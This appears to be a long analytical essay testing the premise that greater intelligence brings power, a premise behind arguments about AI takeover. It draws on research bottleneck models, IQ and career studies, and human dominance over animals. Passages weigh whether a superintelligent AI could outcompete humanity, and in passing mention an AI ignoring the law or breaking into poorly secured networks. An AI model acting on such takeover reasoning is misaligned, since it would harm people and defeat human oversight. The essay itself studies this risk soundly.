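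Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without studying human games, and became far better than any human player. This is good evidence against Chollet's view that a mind must absorb a culture's stored knowledge before it can excel, but poor evidence against Kelly. AlphaGo Zero had a perfect copy of its world, the rules of Go, and could play 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, whereas no laboratory can run that many trials of a cancer drug in the same time.

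Noahpinion, a blog on economics, quotes a later version of Chollet's view, in which intelligence is a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because a ball eventually becomes almost perfectly round. Some tasks do have such a limit. For example, no machine can beat a child who has learned to play noughts and crosses perfectly. But Go players before 2016 might also have believed that they were close to perfection. Chollet admits that individual humans are not quite at the limit, and the analogy does not show how far from it they are in biology or military strategy.

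### Marginal returns and Amdahl's law

Amodei rejects both the belief that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the belief that it would add very little. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a bit more intelligence helps with a given task if nothing else changes. The returns can be small, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Besides chaos, he lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, the laws of physics and human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials, as things that can limit an intelligent system. He acknowledges that an AI that ignored the law would escape some of those human constraints. He expects intelligence to get around many of the limits over time, for example by inventing a test on cells in a dish that replaces a slow test on animals.

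A formula from computer design shows how much a bottleneck costs. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a computation that they can share. If a share p of a project becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 60 go on thinking and 40 on building, testing and waiting.

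| Change | Thinking (weeks) | Other work (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking ten times faster | 6 | 40 | 46 | 2.2 |
| Thinking infinitely fast | 0 | 40 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Thinking infinitely fast, other work halved | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

Going from thinking ten times faster to thinking infinitely fast saves only six weeks. Halving the other work, perhaps because a better theory made half the tests unnecessary, saves twenty weeks. If x is the share of a project that is not thinking, the maximum speed-up is 1/x. This is easily confused with 1/(1 − x), which would imply that faster thinking brings no gain in a project that is all thought.

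We can also use the formula to examine people's guesses. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers with brains a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster, even without faster computers for their experiments. For that to happen, thinking would have to take up about 98% of the time in AI research. Amodei believes that enough talented researchers could make the great discoveries of biology ten times as often or more. If they did this only by thinking faster, thinking would have to take up at least 90% of the research time.

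Amodei is optimistic because past discoveries seem to have been possible long before anyone thought of them. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, but took another 25 years to see its use. A handful of researchers also make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. This is reasonable evidence that biology has missed opportunities, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is, because bacteria have many curious features and in 1990 nobody could tell which would matter.

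### Weak links in research

Economists have developed more flexible versions of Amdahl's law, often called weak-link models because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large number of tasks and progress as a kind of average of how much gets done on each. A parameter θ (theta) sets the kind of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and a huge success at one task can make up for failure at another. As θ falls, the weakest tasks count for more, until at minus infinity only the weakest counts. Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1. Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which they estimated θ for the median field at also about −1. They inferred it from differences among human researchers, so the value for machines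 could be different.

In Jones's main example, a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour inputs, and the rest on people. If all those machines became infinitely good at what they do now, progress would become 2.25 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, removing the machines' share of the delay speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(2/3), or 1.5. The laboratory can then spend the machines' third of the budget on people, which raises spending on human tasks by another factor of 1.5. But infinitely good software would not make telescopes, centrifuges and buildings infinitely good. If AI can perform only half of the non-labour tasks, progress would become only 1.44 times as fast.

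Much larger gains come from AI that takes over tasks people do now. If machines are infinitely good and humans keep a share ρ of their present tasks, the maximum speed-up in the example is 2.25/ρ².

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

Jones concludes that AI must take over roughly half of what human researchers do to speed up research tenfold, however well it performs the tasks it already has. He expects the effect to be enormous in fields that consist almost entirely of thought, such as pure mathematics and software design, and possibly modest in drug development and particle physics. The initial acceleration may also fade if discoveries get harder as a field advances.

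As everyday evidence for bottlenecks, he notes that a computer can do in a minute a calculation for a large statistical study that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the understanding of economics has not improved nearly as fast. This is persuasive for tools that do one job, but less so for a system that can look for the next bottleneck and work on it, a possibility his table of automated tasks is meant to capture.

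Even a small speedup matters in a contest. A group whose research runs 2.25 times as fast as everyone else's gains 12.5 extra years' worth of progress in a decade. Whether it prevails depends on how much friction it meets from other people and how far behind it started, but armies have lost wars to opponents with a smaller technical lead. Weak links make a sudden leap to overwhelming power less likely, but a lead can still grow steadily.

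### How much data a good thinker needs

The models treat the number of experiments as given, but a better thinker might need fewer. Kelly and Yudkowsky disagree most about whether thinking can replace data.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) sides with Kelly and criticizes Bostrom's account of how an AI might rapidly improve itself. In that account, the growth rate of intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that if resistance also rises in step with intelligence, growth is only linear.

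To see how resistance might behave, he looks at prediction, which any powerful agent would need. An ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule,

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

where P(H) is the probability that it gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data D, and P(H|D) is the probability afterwards. A system could improve its predictions by calculating this more accurately, but never more than perfectly. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could not usefully alter its starting probabilities just by thinking, since it would have no grounds for the change. Everything else depends on better data, which have to come from outside.

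Benthall says that the argument is not decisive. It shows that a program that only rewrites itself has a ceiling, but gives little indication of how far below it present systems are. AI companies also keep buying more hardware and collecting more data. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* observes that even linear growth could be dangerous if it were fast, since people might still be unable to keep up.

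Yudkowsky argued the opposite in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. Humans discover slow signals from outside their universe, which turns out to be a simulation. They have years to think between fragments, and they work out a great deal about the senders' physics from a few images. Humans are the superintelligence in this story, and the senders don't realize how much they have revealed. Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible hypothesis by the third frame.

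Considering a hypothesis falls far short of knowing that it is true. For a falling apple, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by about one part in a billion, which is too little for any webcam to register, so the reasoner could not tell from the video which theory was right. The physicist with the four-position dial could not get two bits out of a one-bit reading for the same reason. The story is fiction, so it cannot show how much unused information real data contain.

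In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was drifting in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein explained the drift in 1915 with a new theory and no new measurements of Mercury. Kelly's claim that smarter physicists would learn nothing without new equipment is therefore too strong. But physicists had other theories to choose from, and many accepted Einstein's only after an expedition observed a solar eclipse in 1919.

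Protein folding, which Kelly used in 2008 as part of a fantasy, has since become a test case. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can often predict a protein's shape in minutes, where laboratory work might take months or years. Its predictions have replaced many experiments, but it learned to make them from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over about half a century. An AI system today starts with that archive and most of what scientists have published, so it would have to wait for new experiments only where its aims went beyond existing knowledge. Breaking into a badly maintained computer network, for instance, requires no new science.

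## Intelligence and success among individual people

Schools, armies and psychologists have tested the cognitive ability of millions of people, and researchers have followed many of them for decades to see how they fared. These records are the best way to check Patel's remark that physicists do not run the world. The remark is largely right, but it would also be right if intelligence gave people a real, modest advantage.

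### What the tests measure

An intelligence test is a set of mental tasks, such as completing a pattern of shapes, doing sums or explaining words. People who do well at one task tend to do well at the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and attributed it to a single general ability. In *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, Strenze (2015) cites a later analysis of 460 data sets that found the same tendency. He also notes that people who outscore others in childhood usually still do so decades later. Psychologists usually set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. On this scale, about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 740 scores above 145.

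Some sociologists doubt that there is a general ability. They argue that children from safe and stimulating homes are better prepared for every kind of mental task, so the tests measure social advantage. Strenze does not try to settle the question. Even on Spearman's view, the tests cover only part of cognitive ability, because an hour-long test cannot measure how well a person plans a two-year campaign or judges whom to trust.

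When the correlation between two measures is 0.3, people one standard deviation above average on the first are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average on the second. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, here 9%.

### Schooling, work and money

Strenze combined long-term studies in which people took an intelligence test before anyone knew how their careers would turn out. He calculated the averages for education, occupation and income himself, and took the other figures below from earlier reviews.

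| Outcome | Correlation with test score | Samples or studies |
|---|---|---|
| Level of education | 0.56 | 59 |
| Status of occupation | 0.43 | 45 |
| Productivity of the group a person leads | 0.33 | 14 |
| Promotions at work | 0.28 | 9 |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 | 65 |
| Income | 0.20 | 31 |
| Success as a leader, as the group rates it | 0.17 | 64 |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 | 38 |
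| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 5 |

Test scores account for about 31% of the variation in schooling, based on data from 84,828 people, but only 4% of the variation in income, based on data from 58,758. They are also weak predictors of how well people negotiate and how much others like them, both of which matter a good deal to anyone seeking power.

For a long time, personnel psychologists put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at just over 0.5. They had corrected that figure upward because employers can rate only the people they hired. If employers hired people with high scores, their scores vary less than those of all applicants, which lowers the correlation. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much, often by adjusting studies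 of workers whom employers had not chosen by score. They estimated the correlation at 0.31 for cognitive ability, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions. Other psychologists have objected that the lower figure depends on too many subjective decisions about which corrections to make, so the estimate may be revised upward.

Intelligence seems to be linked less strongly to wealth than to income. In 2007 the economist Jay Zagorsky reported that test scores had correlations of about 0.30 with income and 0.16 with net worth among some 7,400 Americans in early middle age. Once he allowed for other differences between these people, he could no longer detect any relation between test scores and wealth.

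None of these correlations proves that intelligence causes success. Strenze describes three explanations. Intelligent people may be better at solving the problems that come up in a career. Well-off parents may give their children both higher scores and a better start. Or schools and employers may select people by their scores, so that the score itself helps them succeed. He concludes that all three are partly right. Parental income predicts a person's income as well as a test score does, with a correlation of 0.20 for each, but in studies that include both family background and intelligence, each usually still predicts success. *More than general intelligence* cites comparisons within families that suggest intelligence has a causal effect.

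The selection explanation matters most for the power premise. In *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, Falch and Sandgren (2008) compared ability at age ten with earnings between ages 20 and 65, and found that most of the benefit of ability came through schooling. Some of that benefit comes from learning, but some comes from being accepted by universities and employers. A clever agent that they would not accept would lose the benefit that depends on acceptance.

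### What a correlation of 0.3 predicts

A correlation of 0.3 lies between Strenze's figures for income and occupation, and close to the revised one for job performance. Suppose that ability and success both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that we measure both in standard deviations from the average. Then

success = 0.3 × ability + everything else

where "everything else" is unrelated to ability and has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.954.

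A woman with an IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above average in ability. Her expected success is 0.9 standard deviations above average. The top 1% in success begins at 2.33, so factors other than ability must contribute at least another 1.43. That is about 1.5 standard deviations of their combined contribution, and they contribute that much or more 6.7% of the time.

| Ability, in standard deviations above average | IQ | Chance of reaching the top 1% in success |
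|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 115 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 130 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 145 | 6.7% |

Her chance is about 7%, so she will probably not get there, although that is seven times the base rate of 1% and nine times the chance of a person of average ability.

The most successful 1% of people average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in success, so their average ability is 0.3 × 2.67, or 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. That is an IQ of 112, which about one person in five exceeds. In a population of a million, about 1,350 people have an IQ above 145, and roughly 110 of them are among the 10,000 most successful. The other 99% of those 10,000 have lower scores, as do far more people in the population.

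The most powerful people are not the smartest, but that is no evidence that intelligence is useless to them. If it were useless, the top 1% would have only average ability. However, a benefit of this size does not support the stronger claim that a big advantage in thinking is enough to prevail.

### The highest earners

According to the model, average ability should keep rising with success, from 0.53 standard deviations above the mean for the top 10% to 0.8 for the top 1%, but in Sweden it did not. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared about 59,000 men's scores on the army's test at 18 or 19 with their wages at ages 35 to 45. Ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice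 as much as the next 2%, according to Linköping University (2023). Average ability also levelled off among the most prestigious occupations, though less sharply.

The economist Marko Terviö looked for the same plateau in Finland, where the army also tests conscripts, and did not find one. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), he reports that the Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar for the lower 90% of earners. Above that, the Finnish curve gets steeper, and 29% of the men in the top 1% of earnings scored in the highest of the army's nine bands. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) then found almost the same pattern in Norway as in Finland, using records of more than 350,000 men in each country.

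Terviö calls the difference from Sweden a mystery. One possible explanation is that wage records miss some of the richest clever people, since company owners can often take their income as profit instead of salary. Bastani and Waldenström (2021) found that Swedish men in the top tenth for ability responded twice as strongly as the average man to a jump in tax rates, mostly because business owners among them shifted income. But in Finland it made little difference whether Terviö counted income from business. The Swedish result also comes from a smaller sample. Its top 1% is about 590 people, whereas each percentile in the Finnish data has more than 3,000, according to Wash Park Prophet (2023), a lawyer's blog.

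Luck might produce a real plateau. A post on the blog Oikofuge takes a model in which extreme performance can reflect luck more than skill and applies it to the Swedish study. Suppose the ablest people mostly become doctors and engineers, who all earn comfortable salaries, while less able people more often start businesses, most of which fail and a few of which make a fortune. The highest earners would then include many lucky founders, and their average ability could be lower than that of the doctors.

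A general plateau looks doubtful, since the results from two countries count against it and those from only one support it. In all the studies, however, the top 1% of earners are only moderately clever on average. In Finland, their average score was at about the 80th percentile of the men tested. On the blog Marginal Revolution (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen links the Finnish and Norwegian results to his claim that the very best performers in virtually any field are extremely smart. The results do not support a claim that strong. Cowen may still be right about a much smaller elite, but that cannot be determined from these figures.

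Income is also only a rough measure of power. Running a large company is a closer one, and the economists Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer studied who does so in 2018, using the Swedish army's records. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability, about level with doctors, and in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. But for every chief executive of a large company, there were more than a hundred managers who had a better combination than the median chief executive and did not hold such a job.

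### Children with exceptional scores

Intelligence looks more useful in studies that start with very able children than in studies that start with successful adults. In the 1970s, American psychologists identified 1,650 children who, at 13, were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. About forty years later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were senior executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. Together they had published 85 books and obtained 681 patents. In the same research programme, people at the upper end of the top 1% later earned more doctorates and patents than those at the lower end, so extra ability seems to help even at that level.

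Terviö cites a similar pattern for Finnish inventors. About 7% of the men with the highest score on the army's test of visual reasoning later applied for patents, compared with fewer than 1% of those who scored below the median.

The American children had other advantages too, including parents and teachers who put them forward for testing, and the programme itself may have helped some of them. A cut-off can also miss people who go on to great success, as an older study shows. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman chose about 1,500 Californian children for their high IQs. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys he had tested and turned down, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics.

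These studies are still good evidence that ability helps people do original technical work. They are weaker evidence about whether it helps people gain power, since most of the children did not become executives or politicians, and many presumably never wanted to.

### Everything else

In the 0.3 model, "everything else" accounts for 91% of the variation in success. Some of it is motivation and social skill. The Finnish army asks conscripts 218 yes-or-no questions to assess traits such as self-confidence and the desire to lead. Terviö found that these personality scores rise with earnings in much the same way as cognitive scores do, although the two kinds of score correlate at only 0.41. Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024) found in *Evolving Returns to Personality* that different traits lead to success by different routes. Cognitive ability and conscientiousness go with longer education and well-paid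 jobs, whereas extraverts tend to leave education earlier and gain more work experience.

Inheritance and luck also matter. A person can inherit a factory without being clever enough to build one. A researcher on the Swedish study told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and the social environment a person is born into probably play a major role in who reaches the top.

Position can also raise a person's income without any change in the person. Pay in finance rose enormously over several decades. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm found no sign in Swedish records that the industry had begun to attract cleverer people, either on average or among the most talented. Its workers were about as able as before, but the industry had more money to share out.

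Some of this is also thinking, but of kinds that IQ tests barely measure, such as sensing when a rival is bluffing. The correlations therefore probably understate how much cognitive ability contributes to success.

### Nations and individuals

Patel adopted the economist Garett Jones's claim that intelligence does more for nations than for individuals. Jones roughly estimates that one extra IQ point goes with 1% more pay for an individual and 6% more income per head for a nation. Compounded over 15 points, that is about 16% more pay for the individual and 140% more income per head for the nation.

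Garett Jones argues that smarter societies save more, and this extra saving gives other workers better equipment. He also studied cooperation in experiments where American students repeatedly chose between helping a partner and taking advantage of them. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percentage points more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the college admission test. Strenze also cites research showing that teams of more intelligent workers perform better.

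Averaging over millions of people cancels out most individual luck, so the correlation between nations can be very high even if nobody's intelligence benefits anyone else. The fact that national correlations are stronger than individual ones is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that people benefit from each other's intelligence. The gap between 1% and 6% is better evidence, because averaging does not create it.

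But that gap depends on national data of poor quality. In the best-known collection, Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen originally had test results for only 81 countries and estimated figures for more than 100 others by averaging those of neighbouring countries. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative, especially in Africa. Critics found that the figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children with learning disabilities in Spain. A review in 2010 estimated the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa at about 80, whereas Lynn had put it near 70.

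Economists have found similar links between prosperity and scores on international school tests, which use better samples, so the pattern does not depend entirely on Lynn and Vanhanen's data. The direction of causation is still unclear. Rich countries feed and school their children better, which raises test scores, and honest government could raise both scores and incomes. Some of the 6% is probably an effect of wealth rather than a cause. The cooperation experiments support the idea that a group can gain more from intelligence than its members do individually, but they do not show that the gain is six times as large.

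### Differences larger than any between people

Even very unequal test scores belong to people who are alike in most other ways. Someone with an IQ of 145 and someone with an IQ of 85 both need sleep, read at a few hundred words a minute and can be in only one place at a time. A correlation also depends on how much the people in the sample differ. In the 0.3 model, suppose that ability varied ten times as much as it does, while each unit of ability brought the same benefit and everything else stayed the same. The correlation would then be

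3 / √(3² + 0.91)

which is 0.95. Ability would decide nearly everything, although it was no more useful per unit than before. This is the same effect that personnel psychologists try to correct for when they study only the people an employer hired.

The calculation assumes that the benefit per unit stays constant far beyond the range where anyone has measured it. The benefit might shrink, as it seemed to among the best-paid Swedes, or grow, as it did in Finland. People might also refuse to cooperate with a machine.

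Even if the benefit of intelligence stays constant as intelligence rises, beating one person is much easier than beating everybody. An agent ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would have an expected success three standard deviations above average, and would do better than a given person of average ability about 99% of the time. But about one human in 740 is at least that successful. A population of a million would include about 1,350 such people, who could join forces.

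Studies of people are still the best evidence available in some respects. Comparisons between species involve larger differences in intelligence, but species also differ in their bodies, numbers and ways of life. Human studies can measure ability first and success decades later, in the same companies, markets and governments where AI systems would have to compete. They give good reason to think that ability helps there, but very little indication of how much a far larger advantage would help.

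## How humans came to dominate other animals

The figures on careers and incomes come from people, who may all be too alike in intelligence to show what a much better mind could do. Yudkowsky makes this argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He writes that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein, when it should make them think of human beings. Spearman's general ability is a statistic about how people differ, and Yudkowsky compares those differences to millimetre differences in height among giants. He writes that on a scale of intelligence from an amoeba to a human, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein would fit into a small dot.

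Yudkowsky also counts much more than book-learning as intelligence. Persuasion, leadership and long-term strategy are products of the brain too, and humans are better at them than chimpanzees. Humans also invented guns and money, which answers the objection that intelligence is no match for either. Our ancestors had no significant claws, armour or venom, and an observer at the time would have had no reason to expect them to build tanks one day.

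This is a good answer to Patel's example of physicists, because they have nearly the same kind of brain as a president. The joke about chimpanzees is less conclusive, because a chimpanzee also has no schooling, no language and no legal right to sign a contract. A human child who grew up without other people would not run a company either. The comparison therefore attributes everything people have built up together to intelligence. It also leaves out physical differences. Dolphins have large brains, but they have no hands and cannot light a fire under water.

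### Modern brains without modern power

The oldest known skulls of *Homo sapiens* held brains roughly as large as ours, yet people did not farm for most of the species' history. David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, claims in his web-book *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says technologies that gave people real power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture evolved and not because people were born cleverer. A reader quotes this passage in a comment on the LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*.

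Chapman exaggerates how weak early humans were. Long before anyone farmed, people cooked their food, hunted large animals with spears and crossed the sea to Australia, whereas chimpanzees never left Africa. Many of the biggest animals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, although researchers still argue about how much of this the climate caused. Skulls show how big a brain was but not how well it worked, so human thinking could have improved late. But no such improvement could explain the Industrial Revolution, which took people with essentially the same brains from wooden ploughs to railways within a few generations.

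Anthropologists call the missing ingredient cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that each generation inherits, improves a little and passes on. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Vinding (2020) uses it to criticize the analogy that advanced AI will stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees. He argues that people today differ from chimpanzees in having symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology. He thinks a species can go from having none of these to having some only once. Once it has some physics, for example, it can only improve it. He adds that most of the gap between chimpanzees and people today lies between early humans and us, so individual brains can't account for it.

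### Hunger at Cooper Creek

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that culture explains how humans came to dominate other animals. Some of his best evidence comes from European explorers who died, despite good equipment, in places where the local people lived well. Both groups had the same kind of brain, so something else must explain why the locals did better.

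In August 1860 an expedition left Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north, with 26 camels and some 20 tonnes of supplies. Robert O'Hara Burke, a police officer, led it, and William John Wills, a surveyor, was his deputy. They and two others, John King and Charles Gray, made the final leg from a depot at Cooper Creek almost to the northern coast. Gray died on the way back. The other three reached the depot on 21 April 1861 and found that the men waiting for them had left that morning. They dug up the food the men had buried for them and tried to walk out across the desert, but ran short of water and had to return to the creek.

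The Yandruwandha people lived along that creek. They gave the explorers fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose hard spore cases they ground into flour. But Burke was suspicious of them and once fired a shot to drive them off, and they eventually moved away. The three men then gathered and pounded nardoo themselves. Wills wrote in his diary that he had a good appetite and ate plenty of it, yet he kept getting weaker. He and Burke were dead by early July. King went to find the Yandruwandha, who fed and sheltered him until a rescue party arrived in September.

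A likely explanation, published in 1994, is that nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Roasting the spore cases and mixing the flour with a lot of water, as the Yandruwandha did, would have removed much of the danger. Historians disagree about how much of the men's decline was due to the enzyme and how much to hunger. If the explanation is right, nardoo slowly poisoned the explorers while filling their stomachs, and even a brilliant man could not have worked out what was wrong from its taste or texture. The Yandruwandha had inherited a method that worked, and they could use it without knowing about vitamins.

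The story is strong evidence that a good brain is not enough to survive in an unfamiliar place. Everyone at the creek had a human brain, so the story doesn't show what a better one could do. King's survival depended on a partly cognitive ability to make himself useful to strangers and live by their rules, which he managed within weeks.

The size of a group matters as well as its knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Inughuit of north-western Greenland killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors went without both for some forty years, until Inuit migrants from Baffin Island taught them again. The group had lost these skills because it had become too small to keep everything it knew, not because anyone had become less intelligent.

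### What young children do better than apes

If culture made the difference, something must still explain why chimpanzees have little of it. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a reward under moving cups or judging which of two plates held more. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a trick by watching.

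| | Physical tasks solved | Social tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

In one of the social tasks, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children generally copied her, while the apes tended to bite the tube or try to break it. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that small children have an early and specialised talent for learning from other people, rather than being better than apes at thinking in general.

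The primatologist Frans de Waal and several colleagues objected in 2008 that the comparison was unfair. Humans ran all the tests, so the children were interacting with their own species, often with a parent beside them, whereas the apes had to read the gestures of a different species through a barrier. This would lower the apes' scores mainly on the social tasks, where the gap appeared. The equal scores on the physical tasks also need careful interpretation, because many of the apes were adults, while a child of two and a half has most of her development ahead of her. By the time she is ten, she will be far better than any chimpanzee at counting and using tools, partly because of the abilities she was born with and partly because people have been teaching her.

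Herrmann later looked for a general ability among apes like the one Spearman found among people. According to a news report quoted by McNeill (2012) in *monkey business*, one chimpanzee, Natasha, did much better than the other 105, but no single factor predicted performance in every area. Chimpanzees also beat untrained humans at some memory games, though people who practise the best-known one have matched them. These results are hard to reconcile with ranking all animals on a single scale of intelligence. But they don't show that the gap between humans and other animals is small, because an animal can be quicker at a memory game and still be far behind humans at everything that led to the steam engine.

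### How a small difference could have a large effect

Intelligence and culture look like rival explanations only if each works alone. A simple model shows how they could work together. Let K be the number of useful techniques that a group knows. Each generation works out one technique from scratch. It also keeps some share of the techniques it inherits and makes further discoveries by building on them. Together these leave it with s techniques for every one that it inherited, so that

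K(next generation) = s × K + 1

If s is below 1, K stops growing at 1/(1 − s), because losses catch up with discoveries. If s is above 1, K grows without limit. A group that starts with nothing would have the following after 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years:

| s | Techniques known after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1.01 | about 2.1 million |

The last two groups differ by only 0.02 in s, yet one knows about 21,000 times as much as the other. Better imitation and teaching raise s by reducing how much knowledge is lost, and better reasoning raises it by adding discoveries. A larger group also has a higher s, because it has more inventors and is less likely to lose a skill such as kayak-making when a fever kills people who have it.

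The model is far too simple to fit real history, where growth has come in bursts and whole societies have collapsed. But it shows how both explanations can be true. A modest cognitive advantage could push a species past the point where culture begins to build on itself, and culture could then produce nearly all of the species' power. Clearer Thinking (2023), a group that publishes free courses on reasoning, likewise credits human power to intelligence, learning and coordination together. The model also allows a long delay before that power becomes visible. At s = 1.01, a group needs about 70 generations to reach its first 100 techniques, so an observer might watch it for over 1,500 years and notice nothing unusual.

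This evidence only partly supports the power premise. Intelligence seems to have been necessary, since no species with a much weaker mind has built cumulative technology. But the enormous gap in power between humans and chimpanzees does not mean that every increase in intelligence brings a similarly large increase in power. Much of the gap may come from a single threshold that humans have already crossed.

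### Do cleverer animals generally win?

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards that share their forests, but they do not control the leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them. The author, who disclaims any expertise, knows of no general rule that the cleverest animal in a region controls the others. Carlsmith made a similar observation about chimpanzees and mice. The post concludes that a qualitative divide separates humans from other animals, but it leaves open whether another divide separates humans from future AI. It argues that anyone who is 90% confident of a second divide should have a reason, and the author has not seen one.

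A commenter beneath the post argues that the cleverer party can lose even a direct contest if the contest is not like chess. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away his steering wheel, because a sensible opponent will then swerve rather than die. This takes no great intellect, and it works even against an opponent who reasons perfectly. It is a real exception, and nuclear deterrence has some of the same logic. However, the tactic works only if the other side sees the commitment in time and has not already made its own, and a good planner would try to commit first.

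Vinding tests the idea of the small dot with chess ratings, which predict how often one player beats another. A beginner has a rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3,600. In chess, at least, human ability therefore spans much more than a dot, with some 2,600 points between a beginner and Carlsen and only about 700 between Carlsen and perfection. Computers also took more than forty years, and a millionfold increase in computing power, to get from beating novices to beating Garry Kasparov in 1997.

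But these ratings support Yudkowsky's argument more than Vinding allows. A player rated 700 points lower than an opponent can expect less than two points from a hundred games, counting a draw as half a point. Carlsen would have almost no chance against the perfect player, although he is much closer to it than to a beginner. An advantage can decide nearly every game without being large compared with the range of human ability.

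Vinding also argues that we are not in the chimpanzee's position because we can understand, at least in outline, what a far more intelligent system could do. Physics, economics and game theory would still apply to it. That is true and useful, but it would be little comfort in a contest, since a club chess player understands every rule of the game and still cannot predict the move that will beat him.

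### Extinction and dependence

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argue against the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Humans are the only species they know of that has done so. Less intelligent species have also wiped out more intelligent ones. In the late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is believed to have helped cause a mass extinction that removed three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

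Richards and colleagues then list three ways one species destroys another: competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing the climate or habitat. They argue that AI does none of these today. It cannot hunt people, and people decide how much energy it uses. It does not compete with people for resources because they supply its chips, electricity and maintenance. A superintelligent system would therefore have reason to keep us alive, they say. That dependence would end only if mines, ships, power stations and chip factories all ran without human workers, and each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene.

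A student's reply, posted online soon afterwards, accepts most of the biology. The student argues that intelligence usually doesn't decide a species' fate because the differences are too small to outweigh poison, teeth or numbers, but that humans are an exception because they are so much more intelligent than other animals. People didn't hate rhinos, but the trade in their horns brought them close to extinction. The student accepts that AI depends on people, but only for now, because competing countries have reasons to hand more and more of their infrastructure to machines.

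The Devonian plants show that a species can cause an extinction without intelligence. Great intelligence may still give a species the power to cause extinctions, and humans, the one species that has a great deal of it, have caused many. Extinction is also a poor measure of whether one species has power over another, since chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth even though humans control how they live.

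The argument from dependence is better, but the history of working animals is a reason to be careful with it. In about 1915 Americans relied on roughly 26 million horses and mules to plough fields and haul goods. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them, about 3 million were left. People had fed the animals because they needed them, but this gave the animals no control, and the need ended when cheaper machines became available. People are in a much better position than horses because they can see a replacement coming and refuse to build it. Whether they would refuse depends on politics and profit, which Richards and colleagues mention only briefly.

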